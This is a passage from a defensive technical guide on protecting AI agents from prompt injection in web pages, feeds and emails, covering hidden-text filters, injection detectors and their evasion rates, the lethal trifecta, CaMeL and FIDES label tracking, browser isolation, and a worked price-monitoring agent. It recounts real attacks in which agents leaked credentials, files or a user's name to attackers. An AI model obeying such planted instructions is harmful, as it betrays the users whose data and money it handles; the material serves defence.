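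Some of these tests are harder than they look. A paragraph with an opacity of 1 is still invisible if the box around it has an opacity of 0, so the harness must also check every element that contains the paragraph. The background colour to compare with the text usually belongs to a container, and a photograph used as a background has no single colour. To find covered text, Khodayari and colleagues had the browser report which element was on top at a given point.

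Real filters often leave some of this out. The prototype in *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) checks opacity and font size but not contrast, and the visibility test in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* doesn't check colour, so Saxton's white text would pass both.

Khodayari and colleagues' tests are more thorough, but used as a filter they would delete too much, including readable pale text and most of a long article. Lowering the contrast threshold from 4.5 to 1.5 would keep most pale captions and still catch white text on a white background, which has a ratio of 1. No style check would catch a font that displays one letter as another.

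These checks add little overhead for an agent that already runs a browser. The timings in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* suggest that they would make an agent that fetches only text take about 12 times as long per page.

### Reading only a screenshot

Giving the model only a screenshot of the page removes most hidden text at once, so the harness can avoid testing styles.

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* found that giving the model only what a person would see was the strongest defence against hidden text in PDFs, provided that the software does so consistently. None of 25 attacks in one-page files worked on Gemini 3's web chat, which appeared to read the rendered page, while 12 of 25 worked through Gemini's API, which extracted the text. Every attack on the web chat also failed in files of 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of 25 succeeded at 120 pages. The most likely explanation is that the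 service switched to extracted text for long files, which a user would have no reason to notice. A developer who relies on screenshots should therefore check what the harness does when a page is too long or fails to render.

Screenshots can also contain things that people overlook, such as very faint text. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes how subtle changes to dark, busy images can steer an agent, though people are unlikely to notice them. *SnapGuard* (2026) tries to catch text attacks by reversing the screenshot's contrast, extracting the words with optical character recognition (OCR), and looking for wording that might prompt an action.

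### Comparing two views

A harness can also take two views of a page and flag text that appears in only one, as Kind proposed. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages:

1. Extract a block of text from the document.
2. Check whether any of it resembles a known instruction to a model, such as a request for a positive review.
3. If it does, make a picture of the smallest area that the block occupies.
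4. Read the picture with OCR.
5. Report any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the picture.

The area has to be small because the same phrase may appear openly elsewhere on the page, which could make a hidden copy look visible.

PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one, mostly CVs and academic papers, and did not flag six whose prompts were visible. But Murray had found most of these documents by searching for well-known phrases, some of which were also on the tool's own list. This is good evidence that the tool can tell hidden text from visible text, but not that it would recognise an unfamiliar instruction.

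PhantomLint raised three alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, and all three were false. The organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them before the scan or the tool missed them.

The OCR software stands in for a human reader, so PhantomLint can make mistakes when the software reads more or less than a person would. The software could read off-white text on white that no person would notice, which would have made hidden text count as visible, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first. The three false alarms came from text the software couldn't read, including non-English letters and very small print. Speed is the main obstacle to using PhantomLint with agents. On a laptop, it took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per real document with prompts.

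Without the check for suspicious phrases, a comparison would flag a lot of harmless text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. After it removed the markers that automated tools leave behind, 4.9 million (3.4%) still contained hidden text.

Comparing the two views also fails when an attacker controls both and makes them agree. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a second model that checks an agent's screenshot against the DOM, which might show that a fake button is inside an advertising frame. But an advertiser who controls the advertisement's HTML can rewrite the DOM to get past that check.

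### Cases with no obvious human view

A screen shows only the top of a long article, but a person can scroll, so the human view should include everything that scrolling can reach. It should still exclude text placed thousands of pixels above the top of the page, because the browser can't scroll there.

Closed menus are harder to filter. A shop may keep its delivery charges in a panel under `display: none` until someone opens it, and a strict filter would delete the charges. The agent can take an extra step to open the panel and read it as a person would. But the instructions that Brave hid behind a Reddit spoiler tag were also one click away, so people haven't necessarily seen all the text they can reach.

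Screen-reader labels and image descriptions need an exception. If a basket icon's only text is its label, deleting the label could leave a text-reading agent unable to buy anything. The harness could keep the labels of buttons and other controls, limit their length and mark them as labels. A short label can still be false, but it leaves little room for instructions. The harness can also supply the picture along with its description, so that the model might detect a mismatch.

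Many pages also show different prices, languages or recommendations to different visitors, so they have no single human view. A harness that compares two views should take both from the same page load, because copies from separate visits often differ for harmless reasons. This comparison still would not detect cloaking, because both views come from what the server sent to the agent.

API records have no display, so the closest equivalent to what a person would see is the set of fields that the site's own interface shows. For the furniture shop's desk, those would be the name, price and stock status. Someone has to list these fields for each endpoint. Limiting the agent to them would keep the shop's minimum price out of its answers, but it would also keep a shopper's agent from learning about the faulty drawer runners.

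### Injection detectors

A detector checks whether a page contains an injection, wherever the text is. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes Perplexity's first detector, which caught 84.1% of the attacks in the paper's own benchmark. Of the pages it flagged, 97.8% did contain one. It took less than a second per page, compared with 23 to 36 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

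Harmless hidden elements, such as accessibility text and security tokens in forms, made detection harder. Average accuracy across the models tested was about 90% on pages without them and 81% on pages with three. Unfamiliar hiding places also made detection harder. When the researchers left some of them out of BrowseSafe's training, its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.788. In *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025) got attacks past the detector in more than a third of attempts. Encoded text worked especially well. Their employer, Lasso, sells AI security products.

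*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with a much larger test, publishing 38,675 attacked pages, each with a clean copy. Most of the injections came from live websites that Perplexity's browser agent had visited. The researchers also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and compared it with general models given only a written detection policy. The table gives results for HTML pages, with the share of attacks caught calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

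| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, did somewhat worse on Markdown, accessibility trees and screenshots, where it caught 92% to 94% of attacks and flagged 5.8% to 7.4% of clean pages. On screenshots, the best of the four general models tested flagged 28% of clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models.

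BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark. The benchmark is also a limited test of visibility filtering, because Chen and colleagues required every injection to appear in all four forms of the page and moved or discarded those that didn't.

Half of the test pages contained attacks, but Khodayari and colleagues found that injections are very rare on the open web. At a false-alarm rate of 1.35%, a detector checking a million random pages would raise about 13,500 false alarms and find at most a handful of real injections. The problem is milder in Perplexity's own data, where its classifier and keyword rules flagged about 1.09 million distinct pages as possible attacks, but three models that reviewed them confirmed an injection in only 5.3%. An agent that stopped for every alarm would soon annoy its users.

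Detection also needs a separate step, because a model that can recognise an attack may still obey it. Across 15 models, 74% of the injections a model followed during a task were ones it had flagged when asked only to classify the page.

The detector was much less effective against attackers who could revise their text. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. When an automated attacker could rewrite each injection up to 64 times, it succeeded on 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the detector. For attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, the detector lowered the success rate from 82.1% to 66.7%. It also reduced the share of attack-free tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%. These results fit Vardanyan's view that detection makes attacks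 less likely to succeed but does not eliminate any class of attack.

### Attacks in plain view

The main objection to giving the agent only what a person would see is that visible text can also contain instructions or lies. An attacker whose hidden text is filtered out can write something plausible where people can see it. Even a filter that removed everything a person can't see would have let through Saxton's note to AI assistants and the false posts on the copy of Moltbook. Visible attacks can also be harder to detect. In the first BrowseSafe benchmark, average accuracy was about 85% for direct commands but about 75% for attacks worded like the rest of the page.

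But an attacker who writes in plain view risks being noticed. If the invoice fraudsters had put their forwarding instruction in black type, the financial controller might have read it and called the police. A shop that openly told agents to accept a higher price would also be telling its customers, competitors and regulators. When agents see only what people see, people can again notice deceptive text, as they could when they did their own browsing. The attacker then has to find words that influence the agent without alarming people, which rules out most of the crude commands that researchers have found on the web.

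Showing an agent the same content as a person helps only if someone looks at it. Nearly everyone in Chen, Ma and colleagues' study accepted the privacy policy with the malicious clause. A popular page has many visitors, and one complaint may be enough to get an instruction removed. An email has perhaps one reader, and a page whose address is sent to a single agent may have none. People can also read a false claim and believe it. Matching the agent's view to a person's therefore protects best against conspicuous instructions on busy pages and does little against convincing false claims.

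### Deleting hidden text or labelling it

When a harness finds hidden text, it can delete it or pass it to the model with a label such as "not visible to visitors". Deletion is safer for the current task because the model can't follow instructions it never receives. But it also removes evidence that the site may be hostile, so the agent might trust the visible part of the same page.

The best argument for labels is that models followed fewer of Khodayari and colleagues' injections in HTML than in plain text. This evidence is indirect because the test didn't use labels. Models also sometimes warned about an injection and then followed it, so labels can't be the only protection.

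A harness could delete a hidden passage from the model's input, save it in a log, and tell the model only that the page contained hidden text resembling an instruction. When BrowseSafe blocks a page, it similarly replaces the content with a notice that leaves out the details, partly so that the agent doesn't fall for the attack while explaining it to the user.

So much hidden text is harmless that people would soon ignore notices about every instance. PhantomLint flags text only if it is both hidden and suspicious, which is a sensible test for when to warn. The harness can delete other hidden text without a notice, except for the labels and descriptions that the agent needs to use the page.

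## Limiting what untrusted content can make an agent do

Filters let some hostile text through, and models sometimes follow the instructions in it. A developer can prepare for both failures by assuming that hostile text will eventually mislead the agent and limiting what the agent can do when that happens. Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a misled model won't reliably stay within them.

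Saxton's simple rule stops an agent from writing, sending or running anything after it has read a web page. The rule also blocks harmless tasks, such as emailing someone the ingredients from an online recipe. More elaborate designs try to allow these tasks without letting the web page direct them.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", devised a simple test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

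- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

An attacker needs untrusted content to carry the instruction, private data to steal, and an outgoing channel to deliver that data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, however persuasive the instruction is.

In one case from Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the security company PromptArmor hid an instruction in one-pixel type on a page that looked like a software integration guide. Antigravity, Google's programming tool, read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used its browser to send them to a malicious site.

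Developers can easily overlook an outgoing channel. Loading an image or opening a link sends a request to whoever hosts it. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Those emails could display images from outside servers, so opening an email could leak links to the user's files.

The trifecta is too loose a test for some agents because it covers only data theft. The agents that bought the fake licence in Zscaler's sandbox did harm by spending money, and an agent can do harm by deleting files without any outgoing channel. The test is too strict for other agents. An assistant that reads and answers email has all three abilities by design, so Willison's advice to avoid the combination would rule it out.

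### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harmful actions. It lists three properties: an agent can [A] process untrustworthy input, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change something or communicate externally. An agent should have no more than two of them in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. Meta gives these examples:

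| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer limits the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms every booking and payment, and the agent can't open addresses it has made up |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information |
| Internal programming agent | B and C | A filter admits data only from trusted authors |

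An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison objected that an agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C) can still do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

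The rule's protection depends on what counts as removing a property. In one of Meta's examples, an email agent satisfies the rule if it can send new messages only to trusted recipients. The invoice fraud that Sublime Security found might have worked under that limit, because the hidden instruction was to forward the invoice to an address at the target's own company. The rule also applies to a single session, but an agent with long-term memory can carry hostile text into the next one. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's answer.

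The rule is too strict for agents that work in the background, since nobody may be there to approve an action. Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to such agents and hopes that oversight by other models will eventually replace some human approvals.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Both rules treat an agent as a single unit. A developer can give it more freedom by separating the part that decides what to do from the part that reads untrusted content. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the example of a user who wants the top three emails in a mailbox sent to a colleague:

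1. A model called the planner receives the request and a list of tools, but no emails. It writes a plan to fetch three emails and send them to the colleague.
2. The harness fetches the emails and stores them in a variable, without showing them to the planner.
3. The harness sends the contents of the variable to the colleague.

An instruction in one of the emails can't add a step or change the recipient, because the planner finished before any email arrived. But the colleague still receives the planted text.

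This works for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent, where the same steps are right whatever the emails contain. Completing today's items on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the planner can't choose the steps before reading the list.

### A reader with no tools

Many tasks require a model to read untrusted text even if the steps stay the same, such as summarizing the three emails. In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, in which a second, quarantined model reads the text. This model can't call any tools, and the harness stores its answer in another variable that isn't shown to the planner. Hostile text may take over the quarantined model completely, but it can only make the summary bad.

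The harness can also require the reader's answer to have a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries log₂(n) bits. A price between 0.00 and 9,999.99 has a million possible values, so it carries about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. An attacker can't fit a useful instruction into that. Free text has no such limit, so a planner that reads a free-text summary is again exposed to instructions from the original page.

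### CaMeL and the source of each value

Separating the two models doesn't protect the values that pass between them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The plan is correct, but an instruction in the email could make the model that reads it return an attacker's address instead of Bob's.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where each value came from so that the harness can catch this. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

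1. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records its origin.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

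*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar email. The recipient's address keeps its untrusted label because the reader took it from the email, and the injection can't alter the subject or body. A policy could therefore allow the message only if the address is in the user's contacts, or ask the user to confirm it.

### Information-flow control and FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s in which software labels data and combines the labels whenever it combines the data. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives every value two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the value. If a value z comes from x and y, its label is the join of theirs:

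ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

When the labels of two inputs are joined, the result is marked untrusted if either input is untrusted, and its confidentiality label lists only the people who may read both inputs. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

Two policies cover most cases. The harness allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. A developer can relax the first policy for particular inputs, for example by requiring the choice of recipient to come from trusted data but letting the body of the message come from a web search.

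A simple agent becomes nearly useless under these policies once it reads an email from a stranger, because the whole conversation then counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results in variables. Its planner runs again after every step, unlike CaMeL's, so it can adapt. The planner can get a typed answer from a quarantined reader or read a variable itself, but doing the latter makes the conversation untrusted and blocks many later actions.

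These guarantees depend on correct labels and cover only data that the agent passes on directly. If an agent emails Ben only when a confidential report mentions redundancies, Ben can learn from the email's arrival that the report mentions them, whatever the email says. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would block too many ordinary tasks.

### What these designs achieve and what they cost

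Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted injections. FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack when it enforced suitable policies. Without those policies, practical attacks got through every planner, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

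*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The paper describes the loss of usefulness as modest. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because a planner that can't see the screen has to anticipate what might appear on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* has the planner write a program with many branches, such as one that closes a cookie banner if one appears. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for programs on AgentDojo.

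The paper reports that this design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure is generous because it allows five attempts at each task. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically scored tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop programs. The protected version solved 62 of those 109 within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. A real user would need some way to tell which of the five attempts had worked. A small open model solved 24.4% of all tasks without protection and 29.0% with it, but the protected version had three attempts at each. With one attempt, it solved about 22%.

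The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the planner the full history at every step.

### Isolating the agent's browser

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one site from reading the user's pages on another. An agent that uses the user's logins gets around this policy because it reads pages from both sites into the same conversation.

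In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divided the system into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It described four ways data can cross between them when it shouldn't.

| Violation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the conversation | The agent reads a malicious PDF |
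| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the conversation | The agent opens the user's webmail |
| REV_CTX_IN | The conversation changes the user's state on a website | The agent logs the user into an attacker's account |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the conversation leaves in a request | The agent opens an address that contains the user's name |

An attacker has the "lethal trifecta" if they can insert text into an agent's context, get the agent to load the user's private data into that context, and make it send the data out. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several products, which it didn't name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. It recommends running the agent's browser separately, without the user's cookies or history. This stops the agent from reading or changing data in the user's own browser, but the agent then can't use any account unless the user logs in again.

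For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a same-origin policy for agents. The harness would list the origin of every page and file in the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could make requests freely. If it had one origin, the agent could contact only that origin, and if it had several, the agent could make no requests.

This rule would have stopped most of the cross-site leaks, but it would also stop an agent from opening a second shop to compare prices. It would be less effective against attacks within a single site. In one demonstration, a malicious Instagram message made the agent collect other information from the user's account, which the agent could send back through Instagram's chat.

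A list of allowed sites has a similar weakness if strangers can receive data through one of those sites. Willison reports two cases from January 2026. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, could contact Anthropic's servers, so PromptArmor got it to upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Superhuman's email assistant could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and an attacker could use a form to collect the contents of private emails.

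### Checking actions against the structure of the page

A page can include material from many companies, so knowing which site an agent is visiting doesn't reveal who wrote each part. Chrome's agent hides frames that come from sites unrelated to the task. But *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that an advertiser's script can also write directly into the main page, where the browser treats the result as the site's own. On 1,270 real home pages, the browser's records missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed.

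Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses the structure of the page to limit the agent:

1. As the page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element.
2. It works out what each element can do. A link can open a page and a form can send data, but a paragraph can do neither.
3. It picks out a relevant part of the page and shows the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a log of earlier steps. The log contains no page text.
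4. The harness carries out a step only on the element that the model has just read, and only if the element supports that step.
5. The harness asks the user before it acts on anything from a third party.

If an advertisement contains a note that says to click "Buy now", the model might try to obey. But it can act only on the note at that moment, and the note has nothing to click.

To test this, Iqbal told a model to follow any instructions it found and planted an attack in each of 1,091 real pages. The attack succeeded on 73.1% of them when the model read the whole page at once. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got past the planner, and each would then have needed the user's consent. Most of those involved a "Continue" button that the attacker had added, which looked like the next step of a form. Ordinary tasks triggered no request for consent on 979 of the 1,091 pages.

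Planning took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that running more of the calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds. The estimated loss of function was small, at 3.7% of tasks, but that estimate is based on a model's assessment of plans that nobody carried out. The slower planner also can't compare values in different elements, so it can't reliably pick the cheapest of several flights.

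INTACT assumes that the site is honest, and it trusts what the site's server sends. That presumably includes customer reviews, so the harness might click a malicious link in a review without asking. Other systems label untrusted regions instead, but labeling errors can let attacks through. Iqbal cites a test of one such system, Untrusted Content Masking, in which a single wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

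### False values and misdirected actions

None of these designs can detect a false value. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk if it costs less than $250. The planner writes the right program, and the reader returns a number as intended. If a dishonest shop displays $240 but charges $289, the agent places the order. The designs don't block it, because the number contains no instruction and the purchase was part of the plan.

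A strict label policy would block this order because it depends on an untrusted price, but it would also block every legitimate order, since every price on the web comes from someone other than the user. The developer has to check the value itself, for instance by limiting what the agent can spend or comparing the total just before payment.

An attacker can also choose among the steps that a plan already allows, without adding any. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering. For example, many plans include a step for closing cookie banners, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner can get the agent to click it and open a malicious site.

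*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that limits what untrusted values can do within each branch. COBRA blocked every attack in the paper's own benchmark. When the researchers switched off the protection that each attack targeted, 174 of 199 attacks succeeded. These results are strong evidence that a fixed plan isn't enough, but weaker evidence that COBRA would stop attacks its designers hadn't anticipated.

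### Are strict designs too restrictive?

*Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that designs such as CaMeL give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow can't say in advance which logs the agent should read or what it should do next. Even on AgentDojo, where most tasks are much more predictable, strict policies reduced task completion by up to 30%.

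In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is unfair because the protected agents had to finish without any human approval, while the unprotected agents acted as if a person had approved everything. Many products ask for approval before any consequential action. An agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when it can't show that an action is safe. On AgentDojo, this cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

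Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email and the agent does all ten.

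Endorsement is risky when a document contains hidden text. A user who approves the email based on how it looks would also approve an eleventh job that only the model can see, like the sixth problem in Howard's PDF. To prevent this, the harness would need to show the user the exact text the model will read. Trail of Bits recommends such previews but doubts that people will read long ones.

The larger problem is that people approve too many requests. Willison describes a test by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers used a programming agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through, the agent asked to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused. Users might answer more carefully if agents asked less often, but Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this. They counted approval requests on harmless tasks and assumed the user would grant them.

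### How products combine these measures

By September 2026 the major products combined fixed limits with judgements by models. Since its launch in October 2025, OpenAI's Atlas browser has had a logged-out mode that lets the agent browse without the user's accounts. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing requests that could carry private data. Hostile text can still distort an answer in this mode, which is optional because it makes ChatGPT less useful. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

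Google says that Gemini Spark, its personal agent, runs each task in a new, isolated virtual machine. A gateway checks outgoing traffic for sensitive data, and the agent never receives the user's credentials directly.

Anthropic limits which addresses Claude can open in a chat so that an attacker can't have Claude build an address out of private data. Claude's fetching tool used to accept only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude revealed the user's name to the site by following the links that spelled it. The site showed these links only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude-User. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, which prevents this leak but also blocks some ordinary browsing.

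Claude Code relies more on a model's judgement. In its auto mode, which became the default on most plans in August 2026, a separate model reviews each action and blocks those that seem dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in its test of developers. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded.

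Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. Claude Code unpacked an archive and ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. The attack used no harmful instructions, so a check for injected instructions would have found nothing. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials, to limit the damage if either model makes a mistake.

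## A worked design for an agent that monitors web endpoints

The agent in this invented example works for a small furniture workshop that buys birch plywood, usually for about $60 a sheet. Every five minutes it checks the product pages of three suppliers and a JSON price feed from a fourth. When a price falls to $50 or less, it may order ten sheets without asking, as long as the total is no more than $500.

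| Input | Who can write to it | What the agent needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The workshop's owner | Product, target price, quantity, limits, delivery address |
| Product pages | Supplier's staff, companies whose scripts the page loads, customers who post reviews | Price and stock status |
| Price feed | Supplier's staff and anyone who supplies its database | Product code, price, currency, stock status |
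| Redirects, headers and errors | Supplier and its hosting company | Status code and any new address |
| Replies to orders | Supplier | Final total and order number |

The agent's secrets are its logins at the suppliers, a means of payment, the delivery address and the target price. A supplier that knew the target price would have little reason to charge less. The agent can request a listed web address, submit an order to one of the four suppliers and message the owner.

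### From an address to a price

The harness keeps a list of exact addresses, and no model can change it. The harness checks every redirect against the list and stops if the new address isn't there, because a link on a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. The agent will break whenever a supplier changes its shop's web address, but that is tolerable with four suppliers. ChatGPT's users visit too many sites to list, so OpenAI instead lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web.

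Ordinary code reads the feed and keeps only the four fields in the table, so no model receives any of the feed. The product pages need a model because a fixed rule for finding the price would fail whenever a supplier redesigned its page. The harness removes hidden text as well as it can and passes the rest to a reader, a model with no tools or credentials. The reader must return a number for the price, a currency from a short list, and true or false for whether the item is in stock. It never receives the target price.

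*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar reader in a shopping agent. The reader turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the model that chose the product received only summaries of the scores. Instructions planted in reviews had steered the unprotected agent away from the right product in 31.7% of cases. With the reader, they never did, and the agent shopped as well as before. The approach reduces performance more on tasks that need more detail. It cut a bug-fixing agent's success rate from 68.3% to 45.0%. A price monitor needs very little detail, so it should lose little performance.

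As Jacob and colleagues acknowledge, a reader can still pass on false information. The harness therefore rejects any price outside a plausible range, here $40 to $80. This catches a test value of zero or a misplaced decimal point, but not a false price of $45. A narrower range would catch more errors but also reject more of the genuine sales the agent is looking for.

When the price is $50 or less, the harness waits a random time between 10 and 20 minutes, then fetches the price again before placing an order. The regular checks continue in the meantime, and any higher price cancels the order. The second fetch has to bypass the cache, or the harness would compare the first copy with itself.

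This delay protects against false prices that disappear quickly, such as those caused by a mistake during a software update or by an intruder whose change staff soon reverse. It is much weaker against a dishonest supplier, whose server receives all the agent's requests and can keep the false price up until the order arrives. The workshop will also miss any offer that sells out within the delay. That hardly matters for plywood, but the same delay would make an agent that buys concert tickets nearly useless.

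### From a price to an order

If the readings agree and the plywood is in stock, ordinary code orders ten sheets for delivery to the address in the settings. No model chooses the product, quantity, supplier or address. The code also allows only one order a month. Without that rule, an agent that spent $450 at every check would spend $129,600 a day without exceeding its $500 limit.

European payment rules combine limits in a similar way. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30. The exemption applies only while such payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

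Limits in the harness fail if the harness has a bug, so the payment company should enforce them too. Stripe offers tokens that let an agent pay one seller without holding the card number. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* lists a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time among each token's limits.

The price can still change after the second reading, as it did in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, so the workshop's code requests a final quote, including delivery and tax, from the supplier's order endpoint. It cancels if the total exceeds the limit or doesn't match the price read earlier. Code has to read this quote directly, because a page that misled the reader twice might mislead it again at checkout.

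The total could still change in the short time between the quote and the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, guards against this by having the merchant sign the checkout. The buyer's authorisation includes a hash of the signed checkout, and the merchant must confirm that the hash matches the checkout before completing the sale, so a new total would need a new authorisation.

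Finally, a firewall limits outgoing traffic to the suppliers, the payment company and the service that messages the owner. Since a web address can carry private data, the harness requests the listed addresses exactly as written, and the reader has no network access. If a page needs a browser to show its price, that browser will contact other companies' servers, so it should run separately, without any of the agent's secrets. Agents that must browse more widely need a different check. OpenAI checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation and, if it finds any, either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it.

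### Three failures

Suppose a supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to order 500 sheets for delivery to a stranger. The filter misses it, and the reader follows it. The typed output stops the attack, because the reader can return only a price, a currency and a stock status. A subtler instruction could make the reader report $45 for a sheet that costs $60. A second reading after a delay wouldn't help, because that instruction would probably still be on the page, but the final quote would come to $600 and the code would cancel the order.

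However, a competitor could plant an instruction in a review telling the agent to report $79, and that would work. The agent would then never buy from that supplier. The workshop would miss some bargains but wouldn't pay for anything it didn't want.

If an error in the feed shows a false price of $45 for 30 seconds, the agent has only a 10% chance of reading it. If it does, it gets the usual $60 on its delayed second reading and cancels the order.

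If the false price lasts an hour, all the readings agree. The final price check still stops the order if the supplier's checkout charges $60, but if the checkout also charges $45, the order goes through for $450. An honest supplier might cancel it as a mistake. If criminals have taken over the site and never deliver, the workshop could lose the $450, though the monthly limit prevents a second order. The code could ask the owner whenever one supplier is far cheaper than the other three, but a real sale would look the same.

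In the third case, the feed includes an internal note that the supplier will accept $52 from anyone who asks. Field selection removes the note, so it can't affect the agent or appear in a message, but the owner also never learns about the discount. The note remains in the saved copy of the feed, which is one reason to be careful with records.

### Who writes the approval request

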